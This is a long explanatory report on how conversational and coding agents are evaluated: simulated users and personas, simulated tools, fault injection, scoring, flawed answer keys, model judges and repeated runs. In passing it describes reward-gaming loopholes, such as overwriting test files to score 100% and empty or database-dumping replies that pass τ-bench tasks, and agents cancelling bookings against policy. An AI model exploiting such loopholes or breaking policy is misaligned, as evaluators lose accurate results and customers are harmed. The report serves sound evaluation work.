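| GPT-4.1 mini | 45.5% | 41.7% | 39.5% | 45.1% | 45.4% |
| Qwen3-235B | 41.4% | 36.8% | 32.3% | 37.6% | 39.3% |
| Qwen3-30B | 27.9% | 26.6% | 20.4% | 24.8% | 30.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 21.8% | 18.5% | 14.7% | 17.8% | 16.4% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 12.0% | 10.0% | 6.8% | 8.8% | 8.0% |

Small talk hurt every agent's performance the most. In the τ-bench conversations, agents missed a required tool call more often when they also had to chat. Differences of a point or two are within the noise, since 628 runs give a standard error of up to two points for each rate.

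Impatience and half-finished messages, tested separately, lowered GPT-4.1 mini's success rate by only 0.4 and 0.1 points. When the same user showed both traits, the rate fell to 38.1%. A test that varies one trait at a time can therefore overestimate how well an agent copes with people who have several.

Part of the damage comes from the test's limit of 30 steps per episode. All five models apologized far more often to angry users, which Shim and colleagues argue delayed the task and provoked more anger. An agent with more steps might have finished anyway. But the simulated users always gave all the information eventually, whereas some real customers would hang up first.

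An agent's success rate also depends heavily on how the simulator produces a trait. On MultiWOZ's travel and restaurant bookings, GPT-4.1 mini succeeded 92.7% of the time with Shim and colleagues' cooperative simulated user and 80.1% with one who was impatient and sent half-finished messages. With a simpler simulator, whose prompt just described those two behaviours, it succeeded 92.4% of the time. Telling a model to play an impatient customer may therefore not make the simulated customer difficult to serve.

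These agents are old by now, but Wu and colleagues ran a similar comparison with recent ones. On the same 50 bugs, the user was either clear and correct at every turn or followed the changing personas from the logs. An agent scores 0 if it never fixes the bug and (K + 1 − k)/K if it does, where k is the number of turns it used and K = 5 is the limit. A fix in the first turn is worth 1 and a fix in the last is worth 0.2. (A turn in which the agent changes no code counts as half.)

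With the changing user, GPT-6 Astra's average fell from 0.656 to 0.580 and Claude Opus 5's from 0.688 to 0.668, while Kimi K3's rose from 0.428 to 0.470. With only 50 tasks, these shifts could partly be due to chance. The clear and correct user also hints at the cause of the bug, so some of the effect comes from that extra information rather than from the user's manner.

### Counting personas

*MatrAIx* (Li, Hao and colleagues, 2026) offers a much wider variety of users, with 8.3 billion persona records. Each record can have values for up to 1,290 attributes, from age and English proficiency to hobbies and food. A program samples the synthetic records from a graph of dependencies between attributes, which prevents combinations such as a native English speaker with no English. Other records are based on human sources such as surveys, biographies and product reviews. The public release contains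 about a million records, 60% of them based on human sources.

Combining attributes easily produces a very large number of records. Thirty-three independent yes-or-no attributes allow 2³³, or about 8.6 billion, different people. Most of these differences will not affect a given test. Two customers who differ only in their favourite sport will probably return a pair of shoes in the same way, and the largest group in the schema, with 387 attributes, covers lifestyle.

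The MatrAIx project's website, *Simulating the World with 8.3 Billion Persona Agents*, advertises a "live population" of that many agents. In the paper, a persona record becomes an agent only when an evaluator pairs it with a language model. Li and colleagues ran 18,189 trials on eight tasks, each using one of three models. The tendencies of those three models limit how differently the personas can behave, however many persona descriptions are used.

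The best evidence that the descriptions affect behaviour comes from a controlled study of ten attributes. The simulated user correctly showed or suppressed the assigned behaviour in 366 of 400 trials (91.5%). This is a good result for those ten attributes, but the study leaves most of the schema untested and doesn't establish whether a demographic description makes a model act like the people it describes.

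A big collection of personas is still useful because an evaluator who needs 200 older users with little technical experience can select them instead of writing 200 profiles. Li and colleagues also argue that an imperfect but diverse population can expose rare failures before release.

To know whether it has done so, evaluators should count how many users in the trajectories corrected the agent, changed their minds, withheld a detail or gave up, and how many different paths the agent took as a result. Vocabulary size is a poor substitute for these counts. In the test of the robotics sales assistant, SAGE's users had a vocabulary only 2% larger than that of the users without ideal customer profiles, yet they exposed a third more bugs. Running the same simulator more times doesn't guarantee coverage either. Nakash, Kour and Anaby Tavor, in *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User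 Simulation*, point out that repeated full conversations often miss failures that only rare user behaviour triggers.

### Weighting the results

Suppose an agent succeeds with 90% of cooperative users, 70% of terse ones and 40% of impatient ones. Its overall score is

S = Σ w_g s_g,

where s_g is the success rate with group g and w_g is the group's weight. Equal weights give 67%. If 70% of the real traffic is cooperative, 25% terse and 5% impatient, the score is 0.70 × 90 + 0.25 × 70 + 0.05 × 40 = 82.5%. The agent is the same in both cases.

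| Users | Success rate | Share of traffic | Failures per 1,000 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | 90% | 70% | 70 |
| Terse | 70% | 25% | 75 |
| Impatient | 40% | 5% | 30 |

A company that wants to know how many requests its human staff will have to handle needs the traffic-weighted average, which predicts 175 failures per 1,000 episodes. The company can also use the breakdown to decide what to improve first. Raising the agent's success rate with terse users by ten percentage points would prevent 25 of those failures, while the same improvement with impatient users would prevent only five.

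Logs are the obvious source for the weights. In the 13,530 coding sessions that Wu and colleagues used, 53% of users opened with a clear symptom and no theory of the cause, 23% with a vague symptom and no theory, 19% with a clear symptom and a correct theory, and fewer than 3% with a mistaken theory. Wu and colleagues had first excluded the third of all sessions in which no code changed, so the weights leave out anyone who gave up before the agent edited a file. Those users may well have been harder to help.

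The number of test runs per group does not have to match the weights. If an evaluator divided 300 runs according to traffic, only 15 would go to impatient users, and the standard error of their success rate would be about 13 percentage points. Using 100 runs per group would reduce it to about 5 points, and the evaluator could still apply the traffic weights afterwards. The standard error of the overall average would rise slightly, from 2.1 points to 2.4.

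The worst group's rate is the right figure when every group is entitled to a working service, when a failure does serious harm, or when nobody knows the traffic mix. It can also reveal a weakness that is easy to fix. Shim and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on conversations with only cooperative users, and it succeeded with 91.6% of cooperative users but 61.2% of those who asked for unavailable services. After training that included difficult users, the rates were 93.5% and 85.7%. With many small groups, though, the lowest rate will partly reflect chance, so the evaluator should rerun that group before drawing conclusions.

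Differences in success rates between groups of users show how much an agent's performance depends on who is using it. *Can Agents Work for Everyone?* (2026) tests agents that operate phones, and the persona determines what is on the user's screen. The average success rate was 50.0%, but it ranged from 43.8% to 53.1% across personas, and some of the variation remained when the instructions were identical.

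A small spread across different kinds of users is a good sign only if the agent also performs well. In Shim and colleagues' τ-bench results, GPT-4.1 nano had a smaller spread than GPT-4.1 mini (5.2 points against 6.0) because it failed at least 88% of the time with every kind of user.

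## Simulating the tools and environment

When Yusuf Rossi's agent tried to exchange the thermostat, the tool returned an error because the keyboard exchange had already changed the order's status. The mock shop could produce that error because its tools are working code and its database keeps every change. Evaluators who can't build such an environment can instead replay a result from an earlier run or have a language model make up a plausible one.

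### Execute, replay or imitate

Executing the tool call keeps everything the code covers consistent. If the agent changes a record, every later lookup shows the change, whatever steps the agent took. Offline environments of this kind also avoid the expense and delay of calling real services, as *Towards General Agentic Intelligence via Environment Scaling* (2025) points out. Most of the work is in writing the tools and filling the database beforehand.

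*Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, warns that a task may run well in a simulator even when its rules or interface differ from those of the real system. *MCP-Persona* (2026) checked for such differences in coded copies of 14 tools from the workplace app Lark. The researchers took 50 real interactions, half of them failures, rebuilt the state each one had started from, and compared the copy's response with the original. The copies scored about three times as high on text similarity as a baseline that returned generic error messages, because they reproduced the app's own error codes and formats. An agent may need those details to decide whether to retry, correct an argument or give up.

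Replay requires only one earlier run against the real tools. *AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) stores each response under the tool's name, its arguments and the position of the call. When the agent runs again and makes the same call, it gets the same response. Once the agent departs from the recorded path, its calls go to the live tools, which may still reflect changes made in the first run. If the first run cancelled an order, a live lookup in the second could find it already cancelled, even though the agent has only asked about it this time. Mazumder and Lia intend live comparisons for read-only or sandboxed servers, and a sandbox would need a reset between runs.

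A model can imitate a tool with little more than a description of it. In *Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated* (2026), a small language model simulates every tool. Its prompt contains the conversation history and the agent's call. The model checks that the call is well formed, the tool exists and no required argument is missing, then writes an error message or a realistic result. This works for tools nobody has built and for actions nobody would want to carry out for real. However, it requires an extra model call for every tool call, and the text of the conversation may be the only record of the state.

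Suppose a coding agent has to fix a program that exports dates a day early. The agent lists the project folder and finds `dates.py` and `format.py`. It moves the timezone conversion out of `dates.py` into a new file, `timezones.py`, and the tool confirms the edit. Ten steps later, it lists the folder again.

| Method | Second listing | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Executed | `dates.py`, `format.py`, `timezones.py` | The new file is on the disk. |
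| Replayed | `dates.py`, `format.py` | The agent in the recorded run fixed the bug inside `dates.py`. |
| Imitated | `dates.py`, `format.py`, `test_dates.py` | The model wrote a typical project folder and lost track of the edit. |

The simulated listing looks fine on its own, but it contradicts the earlier edit. The agent might now write the file again, put the conversion back into `dates.py` so that it runs twice, or tell the user that the tool is broken. A grader could then blame the agent for a mistake that the environment caused. Conversely, if the agent had forgotten to save the file, an invented listing that included it would hide the failure.

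### How well models imitate tools

Ruan, Dong and colleagues introduced this way of testing agents in 2023 with ToolEmu, described in *Identifying the Risks of LM Agents with an LM-Emulated Sandbox*. To find dangerous mistakes without building or risking the real tools, they had GPT-4 imitate the tools from their specifications. An adversarial version of the emulator set up conditions in which the agent was more likely to do harm, and a separate model judged whether the agent had caused a risk. The benchmark had 144 test cases covering 36 high-stakes toolkits. Human annotators concluded that 68.8% of the failures it found would be real-world failures. The failures are therefore useful as a list of problems to investigate, but a failure rate calculated from the same runs would include many false alarms.

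Later work directly compared imitated tools with executed ones. *Can Language Models Serve as Text-Based World Simulators?* (2024) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on state changes in text games, and the best result was 59.9%.

Liu, Hui and colleagues (2026), in *EnvSimBench*, gave seven newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, everything they needed to work out a tool's result: the complete current state, the agent's call and the tool's code. Each model had to predict the reply and list every change to the state. The researchers then ran the code and checked for an exact match. In a larger follow-up set, with 100 calls for each number of changes, the seven models scored as follows:

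| Changes to the state | Reply correct | New state correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57–69% | 98–100% |
| 1 | 27–95% | 53–81% |
| 2 | 33–93% | 22–39% |
| 5 | 27–87% | 1–6% |
| 7 | 11–89% | 6–24% |

Many of the simulated tools' replies were correct even though the state was wrong. An agent can't detect the error from such a reply until a later call depends on the missing change. Tests like τ-bench score the final database, so these errors would directly affect the score.

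Exact match is a harsh standard. Among the failures with three or more changes in the original test, about a quarter involved values such as timestamps, which a model can't predict without running the code. A timestamp that is off by a minute would rarely affect an agent, but other errors would. For example, one call marked task T-002 as completed, and the prompt listed the task as "in progress". DeepSeek-V3.2 returned an error saying the task was "already completed", Gemini 3.1 Pro invented an unmet dependency, and MiniMax-M2.7 reported that the task didn't exist.

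Letting the models reason first made little difference. In the original test, the best model got 24.7% of the changed states right with reasoning and 23.0% without. The test was also easier than a long episode in one respect, because every call started from the correct state. In a long episode, the simulator usually has to reconstruct the state from a conversation that includes its own earlier mistakes.

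### OpenAI's experiment with coding sessions

OpenAI wanted to preview how a new model would behave as a coding agent inside the company. Running it on live systems could cause the damage the test was meant to predict, such as leaked data, and rebuilding every outside system was impractical. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) therefore had a language model generate the responses to tool calls. They sampled about 120,000 trajectories from employees' sessions with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, using only trajectories for which they had the full state of the code.

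The original agent was GPT-5.4. For each trajectory, the researchers kept the conversation up to the final user message and had GPT-5.5 carry on from there, with a second copy of GPT-5.4 simulating the tools. They gave this simulator four aids:

- The original trajectory. If the new agent makes a call that the old one also made, the simulator can return the same result, including a temporary service failure. For a similar call, it can adapt the old result.
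- The codebase as it was at the time, in an isolated container, including files that nobody had committed yet. The simulator can run the agent's commands there if they don't need the network or other outside systems.
- A searchable database of tool calls and responses from other conversations, which shows what a given tool's output usually looks like.
- Read-only access to network services, so that the simulator can find out what a request would probably have returned.

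To measure realism, they showed another GPT-5.4 model the shared beginning of a conversation followed by two endings in random order, one real and one simulated, and asked which was real. It picked the simulated ending 11.6% of the time without the aids and 49.5% of the time with all four, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Each aid helped on its own, and the benefits appeared to add up.

With all four aids, the simulator can combine the three methods by executing commands in the container, reusing recorded results and making up the rest. In the date exporter example, it could list the folder in the container, where `timezones.py` would exist as long as the simulator had applied the agent's edit there. The 49.5% is therefore strong evidence for giving a simulator real material to work with, but it is little evidence of how well a model imitates tools from a description alone.

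Parity with one judge is also a limited result. The judge and the simulator were the same model, so they may share blind spots that another model or an experienced engineer would not. Williams and colleagues had agents improve the two prompts over eight rounds, alternately making the simulator more convincing and the judge harder to fool. This is fairer than improving only the simulator, but a judge from outside that process might still easily tell the endings apart. The agent was also GPT-5.4 in the real endings but GPT-5.5 in the simulated ones. If the judge rated GPT-5.5's style of work as more convincing, that could have offset flaws in the simulated tool results.

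More importantly, the judge was choosing the more realistic ending, and a realistic result can be wrong. Suppose the agent's change breaks a program and the simulator reports that all 42 tests passed. The report looks real, but it will lead the agent to deliver broken code instead of repairing it. The cases a developer would most like to know about before release, where the new agent does something the old one never tried, also carry the greatest risk of this error because the original trajectory is less useful there.

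OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that when GPT-5.4 repeated its own recorded sessions with simulated tools, its rates of misbehaviour were "just about" within the error bars of the real rates. This is encouraging, although a model repeating its own sessions probably stays closer to the recorded path than a new model would. In OpenAI's forecasts for ordinary chats, differences between the simulated and real environments caused most of the largest errors.

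Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, produced much less realistic simulations on a similar task. They took the first user message from 50 real sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and had a model simulate the rest of the environment. The agent under test then compared each simulated session with the real one. They tried revising the simulator's actions in response to the tested model's criticism, and running the agent inside the real Claude Code software. Even with the better of these two improvements, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 picked the simulated session over the real one less than 20% of the time. Their simulator had to invent the project from one message, while OpenAI's had the actual code and the original session, which probably explains much of the gap. The two studies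 also used different judges and agents, and Ahlqvist and colleagues did not check their realism judgements against human ones.

### Making tools fail on purpose

Real tools time out, reject requests and return old data. An agent that has only worked with reliable tools may handle these failures badly, so evaluators inject faults by replacing or delaying selected tool responses.

*ReliabilityBench* (2026) defines a fault by its probability, its effect on the response and whether a retry can succeed. Whether a retry can succeed determines what the agent should do. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) injects faults into tools that otherwise really execute. In its tests, a retry after a timeout succeeds half the time, but retrying never fixes a denied permission or a corrupted result, so an agent that keeps retrying in those cases wastes its steps.

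Stale data is harder for agents to handle than a timeout because no error signals it. Mazumder and Lia asked five agents for the current population of India and replaced the tool's 2024 figure with one from the 2011 census. Three of the agents presented the old number as current, although the tool's response included the year. Each agent faced ten scenarios per fault and passed a scenario if it acknowledged the timeout or flagged that the data might be out of date. On average, the agents passed 8.6 scenarios for timeouts and 5.0 for stale data.

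Timeouts and stale data also need different remedies. For the weakest agent, built on Llama 3.3, automatic retries raised the score on timeouts from 3 out of 10 to 10. On stale data the score went from 4 to 3, which is no real change. Repeating the request returns the same outdated number, so the agent would need to check the date or consult another source.

A tool can also report success when nothing has happened. He, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *SSCBench*, built this fault into τ-bench's airline domain: the agent changes a reservation, the tool returns "success", and the database stays as it was. An agent that then tells the customer the flight has changed is wrong, but it may have had no reason to doubt the tool. The failure is much worse if the agent looked up the reservation before replying and saw the old flight. Across this and three other faults, He and colleagues found 44 runs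 in which the agent relied on the false information and evidence against it appeared at some point. The evidence appeared before the agent first used the information in only 17 of those runs, so counting all 44 as cases of ignored evidence would overstate the problem.

Evaluators also have to check that the fault occurred. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026), timeouts took effect in 99% of the trials meant to include them. Removing a tool took effect in only 71%, because the agent didn't always call that tool. The researchers excluded trials where the fault didn't occur, since including them would have made the agents look more robust than they were.

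The fault rate also has to be chosen carefully, because injected faults accumulate over a task, as an agent's own errors do. If each call has an independent 10% chance of a fault, an agent has a 27% chance of meeting at least one in three calls and a 65% chance in ten. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) sets its fault rate per step, so its longer tasks are harder partly because they contain more faults.

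In *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026) classified incidents reported in 57,240 discussions from the public code repositories of tools that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP). They then injected errors, delays, hangs and wrong values in the proportions they found. The average task score of agents built on two open models fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10. The model with 120 billion parameters did not keep a larger share of its score than the model with 20 billion.

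The proportions are realistic, but the drop doesn't predict what would happen in deployment. Bug reports leave out the many calls that work, and they over-represent persistent faults, which are easier to reproduce. About 91% of the faults in the mix were permanent, so once one took effect, every later call it applied to failed. If a task depends on a tool that never recovers, even a perfect agent can only explain why it has to stop.

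## Scoring a trajectory and repeating the run

Rossi's agent scored 0 for exchanging one item instead of two. It would also have scored 0 if it had exchanged nothing, or if it had sent him the wrong keyboard and charged the wrong card. It would have scored 1 if it had got the order right without asking for his consent. To tell such runs apart, evaluators score each trajectory in several ways.

### Different scores for the same episode

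A final-state check, like τ-bench's database comparison, takes almost no compute, produces the same result every time and doesn't depend on how well the agent talks, but it misses anything that doesn't change the database's final state.

τ-bench's search for required facts in the agent's messages is easy to fool. If a customer asks how many T-shirt designs are in stock and the right answer is 10, "it isn't 10" passes, and so does a message listing every number up to 50. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, include both problems in a checklist for people who build agent tests.

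Some rules, such as asking before changing an order, have to hold at every step. A rule check therefore goes through the actions one by one:

R_rule(x) = ∏ₜ 1{aₜ breaks no rule, given hₜ}.

One violation makes the product 0, whatever the agent does afterwards. Code can check many rules about tool calls, for example that a refund goes to the original payment method. Checking rules about what the agent said usually takes a person or a language model. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to check whole τ-bench trajectories for unauthorized changes, wrong amounts, skipped identity checks and cases where a customer persuaded the agent to break policy. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation, and the newest models had far fewer violations overall.

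Rule checks find problems that checking the final state misses. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) cites a study of τ²-bench's airline tasks in which 8% to 17% of the calls that changed the database broke the policy even though the final state was correct.

A language model can also grade the whole transcript on whatever qualities its prompt describes. It doesn't need an expected answer, so companies can use it on live conversations, which don't have one.

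Users can rate the conversation themselves. They know best whether the agent was rude or tiring, but they may know only what the agent told them about the result. Mei Patel would probably have been pleased, because the agent told her that two updates had succeeded, even though her second parcel was still going to the wrong house. A simulated user's rating is weaker evidence because the model is predicting how a person would feel. Finding out whether people's judgments match τ-bench's reward requires real participants.

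Cost and length are usually scored separately from accuracy. On Princeton HAL's *TAU-bench Airline*, a leaderboard that lists both accuracy and cost, DeepSeek R1 solved 10% of the tasks for $30.18 and GPT-4.1 solved 16% for $17.85. In its newer banking tests, Sierra found that one model took nine times as long as another with similar accuracy. But shorter is not always better. Rossi's agent should have added one more sentence to ask whether he had anything else to exchange.

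These scores often disagree about the same episode:

| Episode | Final state | Rules | User's likely rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rossi's agent exchanges only the keyboard | fail | fail (no reminder to list every item) | low |
| Patel's agent corrects one of her two orders | fail | pass | high, until the parcel goes astray |
| An agent processes the right return without asking for confirmation | pass | fail | high |
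| An agent cancels a flight that the policy says it must not cancel | fail | fail | high |
| An agent sends empty replies to a customer who wants a forbidden refund | pass | pass | low |

If every requirement is essential, the evaluator can multiply the pass-or-fail scores, as τ-bench does with its two. With an average, a pleasant tone could make up for a wrong refund. Similarly, Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1% would have an excellent average.

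### Why a fixed path is a poor answer key

Requiring an agent to make a predetermined sequence of tool calls can penalize it for responding correctly to the simulated customer. The customer may give an email address in one run and a name and postcode in the next, and the agent then needs a different lookup.

Runs also diverge quickly when no user is involved. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 runs of coding agents on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues. Two runs on the same issue typically diverged within the first 1% of their text. In one case, two runs produced the same 93 tokens (short pieces of text) before one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first run searched a single file and put its change in the wrong place. The second searched a whole folder, read more of the code and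 solved the task.

*SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) found overly specific answer keys in τ-bench's airline tasks. In one task, a customer wanted to change a flight, replace the passenger and add three bags. The policy allowed the agent to make these changes in several orders, but the key accepted only one. In another task, the key expected a booking without checked bags, although a booking with three, six or nine bags would also have complied with the policy.

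Cuadron and colleagues also measured which departures from a reference run matter. They compared each run with the reference on the number of write calls, which change the database, and read calls, which do not. For Claude Sonnet 4 on the airline tasks, each additional mismatch in write calls cut the odds of success by 96%, compared with 19% for read calls. For GPT-5, mismatches in read calls had no detectable effect. Part of this contrast arises because the scoring checks the final database, which only write calls can alter. Even so, a test that counted every lookup would mostly penalize harmless variation.

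A better specification lists the changes that must and must not happen, and the conditions that must hold before each one. For Rossi, it would require one exchange call containing both items, no other change to his account, and an explicit yes before the call. The agent could look up the order and the stock in any sequence.

### Faulty tasks and faulty rewards

Zhu and colleagues audited ten widely used agent benchmarks for task validity and outcome validity. A benchmark has task validity if an agent can solve a task only by having the ability under test, and outcome validity if a passing score means that the agent solved the task. Seven of the ten had flaws in task validity, and seven had flaws in outcome validity. In one software engineering benchmark, an agent could score 100% by overwriting the files that contained the tests.

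τ-bench was among the ten. In 38% of its airline tasks, the correct final state is an unchanged database, because the customer asks for something the policy forbids. An agent that returns only empty replies passes all of these tasks, which puts it ahead of an agent built on GPT-4o, at 35%. In another 2% of the tasks, the scoring code looks for text copied from the database, so an agent that sent the customer the entire database would pass. The shop has the same two weaknesses in 6% and 3.6% of its tasks.

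Requiring a clear refusal in the agent's messages would close the larger loophole. Evaluators can find both loopholes by testing a do-nothing agent and a tell-everything agent before they test a real agent.

Other faults make a good agent fail. Cuadron and colleagues reviewed every τ-bench task and found answer keys that broke the test's policy. One key required the customer to exchange an item for the identical item. Another gave a customer a $150 certificate for a delayed flight, although the policy allows this only after a change or cancellation, and the customer wanted neither. The instructions for 31 of the 50 airline tasks and 53 of the 115 shop tasks were also too vague. For example, one task told the customer to pay with "the credit card" when two were on file and the key accepted only one.

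Cuadron and colleagues corrected the tasks and tested three models on both versions, averaging over three runs:

| Agent | Airline, original | Airline, corrected | Shop, original | Shop, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 45.3% | 78.9% | 77.1% | 81.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.3% | 72.1% | 73.3% | 82.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 49.3% | 58.5% | 64.3% | 66.9% |

Correcting the faults moved GPT-5 from last place to first on the airline tasks. The faults had lowered its score by 34 points and Qwen3's by only nine, so adding the same amount to every score would not have produced the right ranking. Some of the gain may come from easier conversations rather than fairer scoring, because the corrections also gave the simulated customers clearer instructions.

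Bad answer keys distort other measurements too. Rabanser and colleagues asked agents after each task how confident they were. The agents' confidence matched their results better on the 26 airline tasks with no known faults than on all 50. An agent that correctly solves a task and is sure of it looks overconfident if a wrong key marks it as failed.

Sierra has added many outside corrections, including those from Amazon's audit, to τ³-bench, the current version, but its new banking tasks have faults of their own. *SENTINEL* (2026) describes a replay of 2,572 failed runs on these tasks, which revealed that no correct agent could pass some of them. The expected database either contradicted the policy and the customer's instructions or depended on details they left open. Auditors also have to read the runs that passed, because replaying failures finds answer keys that are too strict but misses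 those that are too lenient.

### How far to trust a model judge

A language model that judges transcripts can give consistent verdicts and still be wrong about whether the task was done. Im ran 2,160 airline and shop episodes from τ²-bench and compared such a judge with the database check. When the judge assessed the same episode twice, it gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time. It agreed with the database check on only 56.2% of episodes, while two unrelated scores that each passed half the episodes would agree on 50%.

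Two people then labelled 120 of the episodes by hand, and in 11 of these the agent had made a change that the policy forbade. In one, an airline agent cancelled a booking it should have refused to cancel, and the conversation ended politely. The judge passed 10 or 11 of the 11, depending on how much material it received. A stronger model passed six. When Im gave the stronger model the policy as well, it caught all 11 but also failed most of the episodes the agent had handled correctly. Eleven episodes is a small sample, but even if the judge passed only 10 of them, a 95% confidence interval for its pass rate on such episodes starts at about 59%.

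A simple rule that uses no language model caught all 11. It checks whether the task called for a change to the database and whether one was made. The rule is a useful minimum standard for judges, but it can't replace them. Someone has to know in advance whether a change is called for, and the rule would have passed Rossi's episode, because an exchange was due and one was made.

Confident closing messages are part of the problem. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) tested judges on 295 τ²-bench trajectories with several prompts. One prompt had the judge work through a checklist, and another showed it only the user's requests and the tools' output, with nothing the agent had written. Im reports that Advani's judges reached an AUROC of at most 0.65. AUROC is the probability that a judge ranks a randomly chosen failure and a randomly chosen success in the right order, and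 guessing gives 0.5.

Judges do much better when they are given specific things to check. Chong and colleagues gave their judge a list of subgoals for each task and took the majority verdict over several runs. The judge's agreement with a human rater was 0.84 to 0.92 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Judging whether the agent reached a listed subgoal is easier than judging whether a whole conversation was acceptable, and someone has to write the subgoals for each task.

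Human labels are not perfect either. For *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), graduate students reviewed 931 runs by agents that operate phones. Before discussing their disagreements, two annotators agreed on whether a run had succeeded 88.4% of the time on average. A judge that agreed with an individual annotator about that often would do as well as a second annotator.

Comparing two agents is harder than scoring one, because the judge may make different mistakes with each. Let s be an agent's true success rate, TPR the share of its successful runs that the judge passes, and FPR the share of its failed runs that the judge passes. The judged success rate is

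q = FPR + (TPR − FPR) · s.

If the judge has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 30%, agents that really succeed 60% and 70% of the time score 66% and 72%. The gap shrinks from ten points to six, but the order is right. Suppose a new version of the 60% agent is no better at the task but describes its failures more convincingly, so the judge passes 40% of them. The new version scores 70%, four points more than the old one.

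*Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) found that all three judges in its main coding analysis made different errors with different agents and accepted more of the failed fixes when the agent was more capable. On τ-bench, one judge reversed a nine-point difference between two customer-service agents because it penalized a procedural habit that does not affect the reward.

Li also tried correcting the judges using their known error rates on the previous version. This raised the average error in the coding comparisons from 3.8 points to 19.5. The correction divides by the true positive rate minus the false positive rate, so it enlarges any error that the old rates don't capture. Labelling a sample of current runs from both versions is safer, but the judge then contributes little. With 80 labelled tasks, adding its verdicts narrowed the confidence interval by only 5%.

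### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

A perfect scoring method still leaves the agent's own randomness. Suppose an evaluator runs one scenario n times and the agent succeeds c times. Two measures describe what would happen in k attempts. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of them succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all of them do. The estimators are

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

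pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, and is 0 if b is larger than a. The evaluator averages each one over the scenarios.

With n = 8 runs, c = 6 successes and k = 4, pass@4 is 1, because there are only two failures and any four runs must include a success. Pass^4 is 15/70, or about 0.21. Raising the success rate of 6/8 to the fourth power would give 0.32, but this estimate is too high on average when n is small. For k = 1, both estimators equal the success rate of 0.75.

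Pass@k is suitable when something, such as a set of software tests, can pick out the good attempt. A customer can't choose the best of five attempts after an agent has wrongly cancelled their flight, which is why Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k with τ-bench.

Two agents with the same average can be very different to work with:

| Agent | Average success | pass@4 | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds 75% of the time on every task | 75% | 99.6% | 32% |
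| Always solves three quarters of the tasks and never the rest | 75% | 75% | 75% |

A company could deploy the second agent and have its staff handle the remaining quarter of requests, but with the first agent it could not tell in advance which customers would have a bad experience.

Real agents fall between these extremes. In the original τ-bench shop, GPT-4o succeeded in about 61% of single runs, and its pass^8 was about 25%. If every task had been equally difficult for it, pass^8 would have been 0.61⁸, or about 2%, so it must have almost always solved a good number of the tasks. One of Bjarnason and colleagues' coding agents, built on DeepSWE-preview, had an average success rate of 34.4%, a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%. For a stronger one, built on Devstral-2, the same three figures were 63.5%, 76.2% and 49.1%.

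Bjarnason and colleagues ran each configuration ten times on all 500 issues, and its best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. The variation was just as large at temperature zero, where the model always chooses its most likely next token, because small numerical differences in how the hardware processes a request can still change which token that is.

Rabanser and colleagues measured consistency in 15 models, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, with five runs per task. Their measure is

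C_out = (1/T) Σₜ (2p̂ₜ − 1)²,

where T is the number of tasks and p̂ₜ is the observed success rate on task t. It equals 1 if every task always has the same result, and 0 if every task succeeds exactly half the time. Five runs make agents look somewhat more consistent than they are. An agent that tossed a coin on every task would score 0.2 on average, and the agent in the table that succeeds 75% of the time on everything would score about 0.40 instead of its true 0.25.

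Princeton HAL's *Consistency on τ-bench (airline, clean)* lists this measure for 13 agents on the 26 sound airline tasks. Accuracy and consistency together determine pass^2 for five runs, so the last column follows from the other two:

| Average success | Outcome consistency | pass^2 |
|---|---|---|
| 83.1% | 0.77 | 76% |
| 80.8% | 0.65 | 70% |
| 78.5% | 0.50 | 63% |
| 65.4% | 0.31 | 44% |
| 32.1% | 0.69 | 22% |

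The top three agents differ by less than five points in average success rate but by 13 points in how often they succeed twice in a row. The agent at the bottom is quite consistent because it reliably fails most tasks, so a consistency score means little without the accuracy score.

These differences are rough because they come from 26 tasks. Overall, Rabanser and colleagues found that reliability improved much more slowly than accuracy over 24 months of model releases. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA, a test of general assistants. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a capable model has more ways to approach the same task.

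A model's average pass rate can be stable across runs even when its results on individual tasks vary. In *AgentPersonaBench* (2026), which tests how well models play assigned personas, the standard deviation of a model's pass rate over three repeats was at most 2.0 points, but two repeats gave the same result on only 74% to 92% of tasks. Agreement beyond chance was lowest in open-ended chat. One run per task is enough to compare models to within a few points, but it isn't enough to tell which tasks a model can do.

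### More scenarios or more repeats

An evaluator with a budget of 1,600 runs has to decide how to divide them. Suppose there are m scenarios and p personas, every persona appears in every scenario, and each combination runs r times. If the scenarios and personas are random samples from larger populations, the variance of the mean score is

Var = σ²_s/m + σ²_p/p + σ²_sp/(mp) + σ²_e/(mpr).

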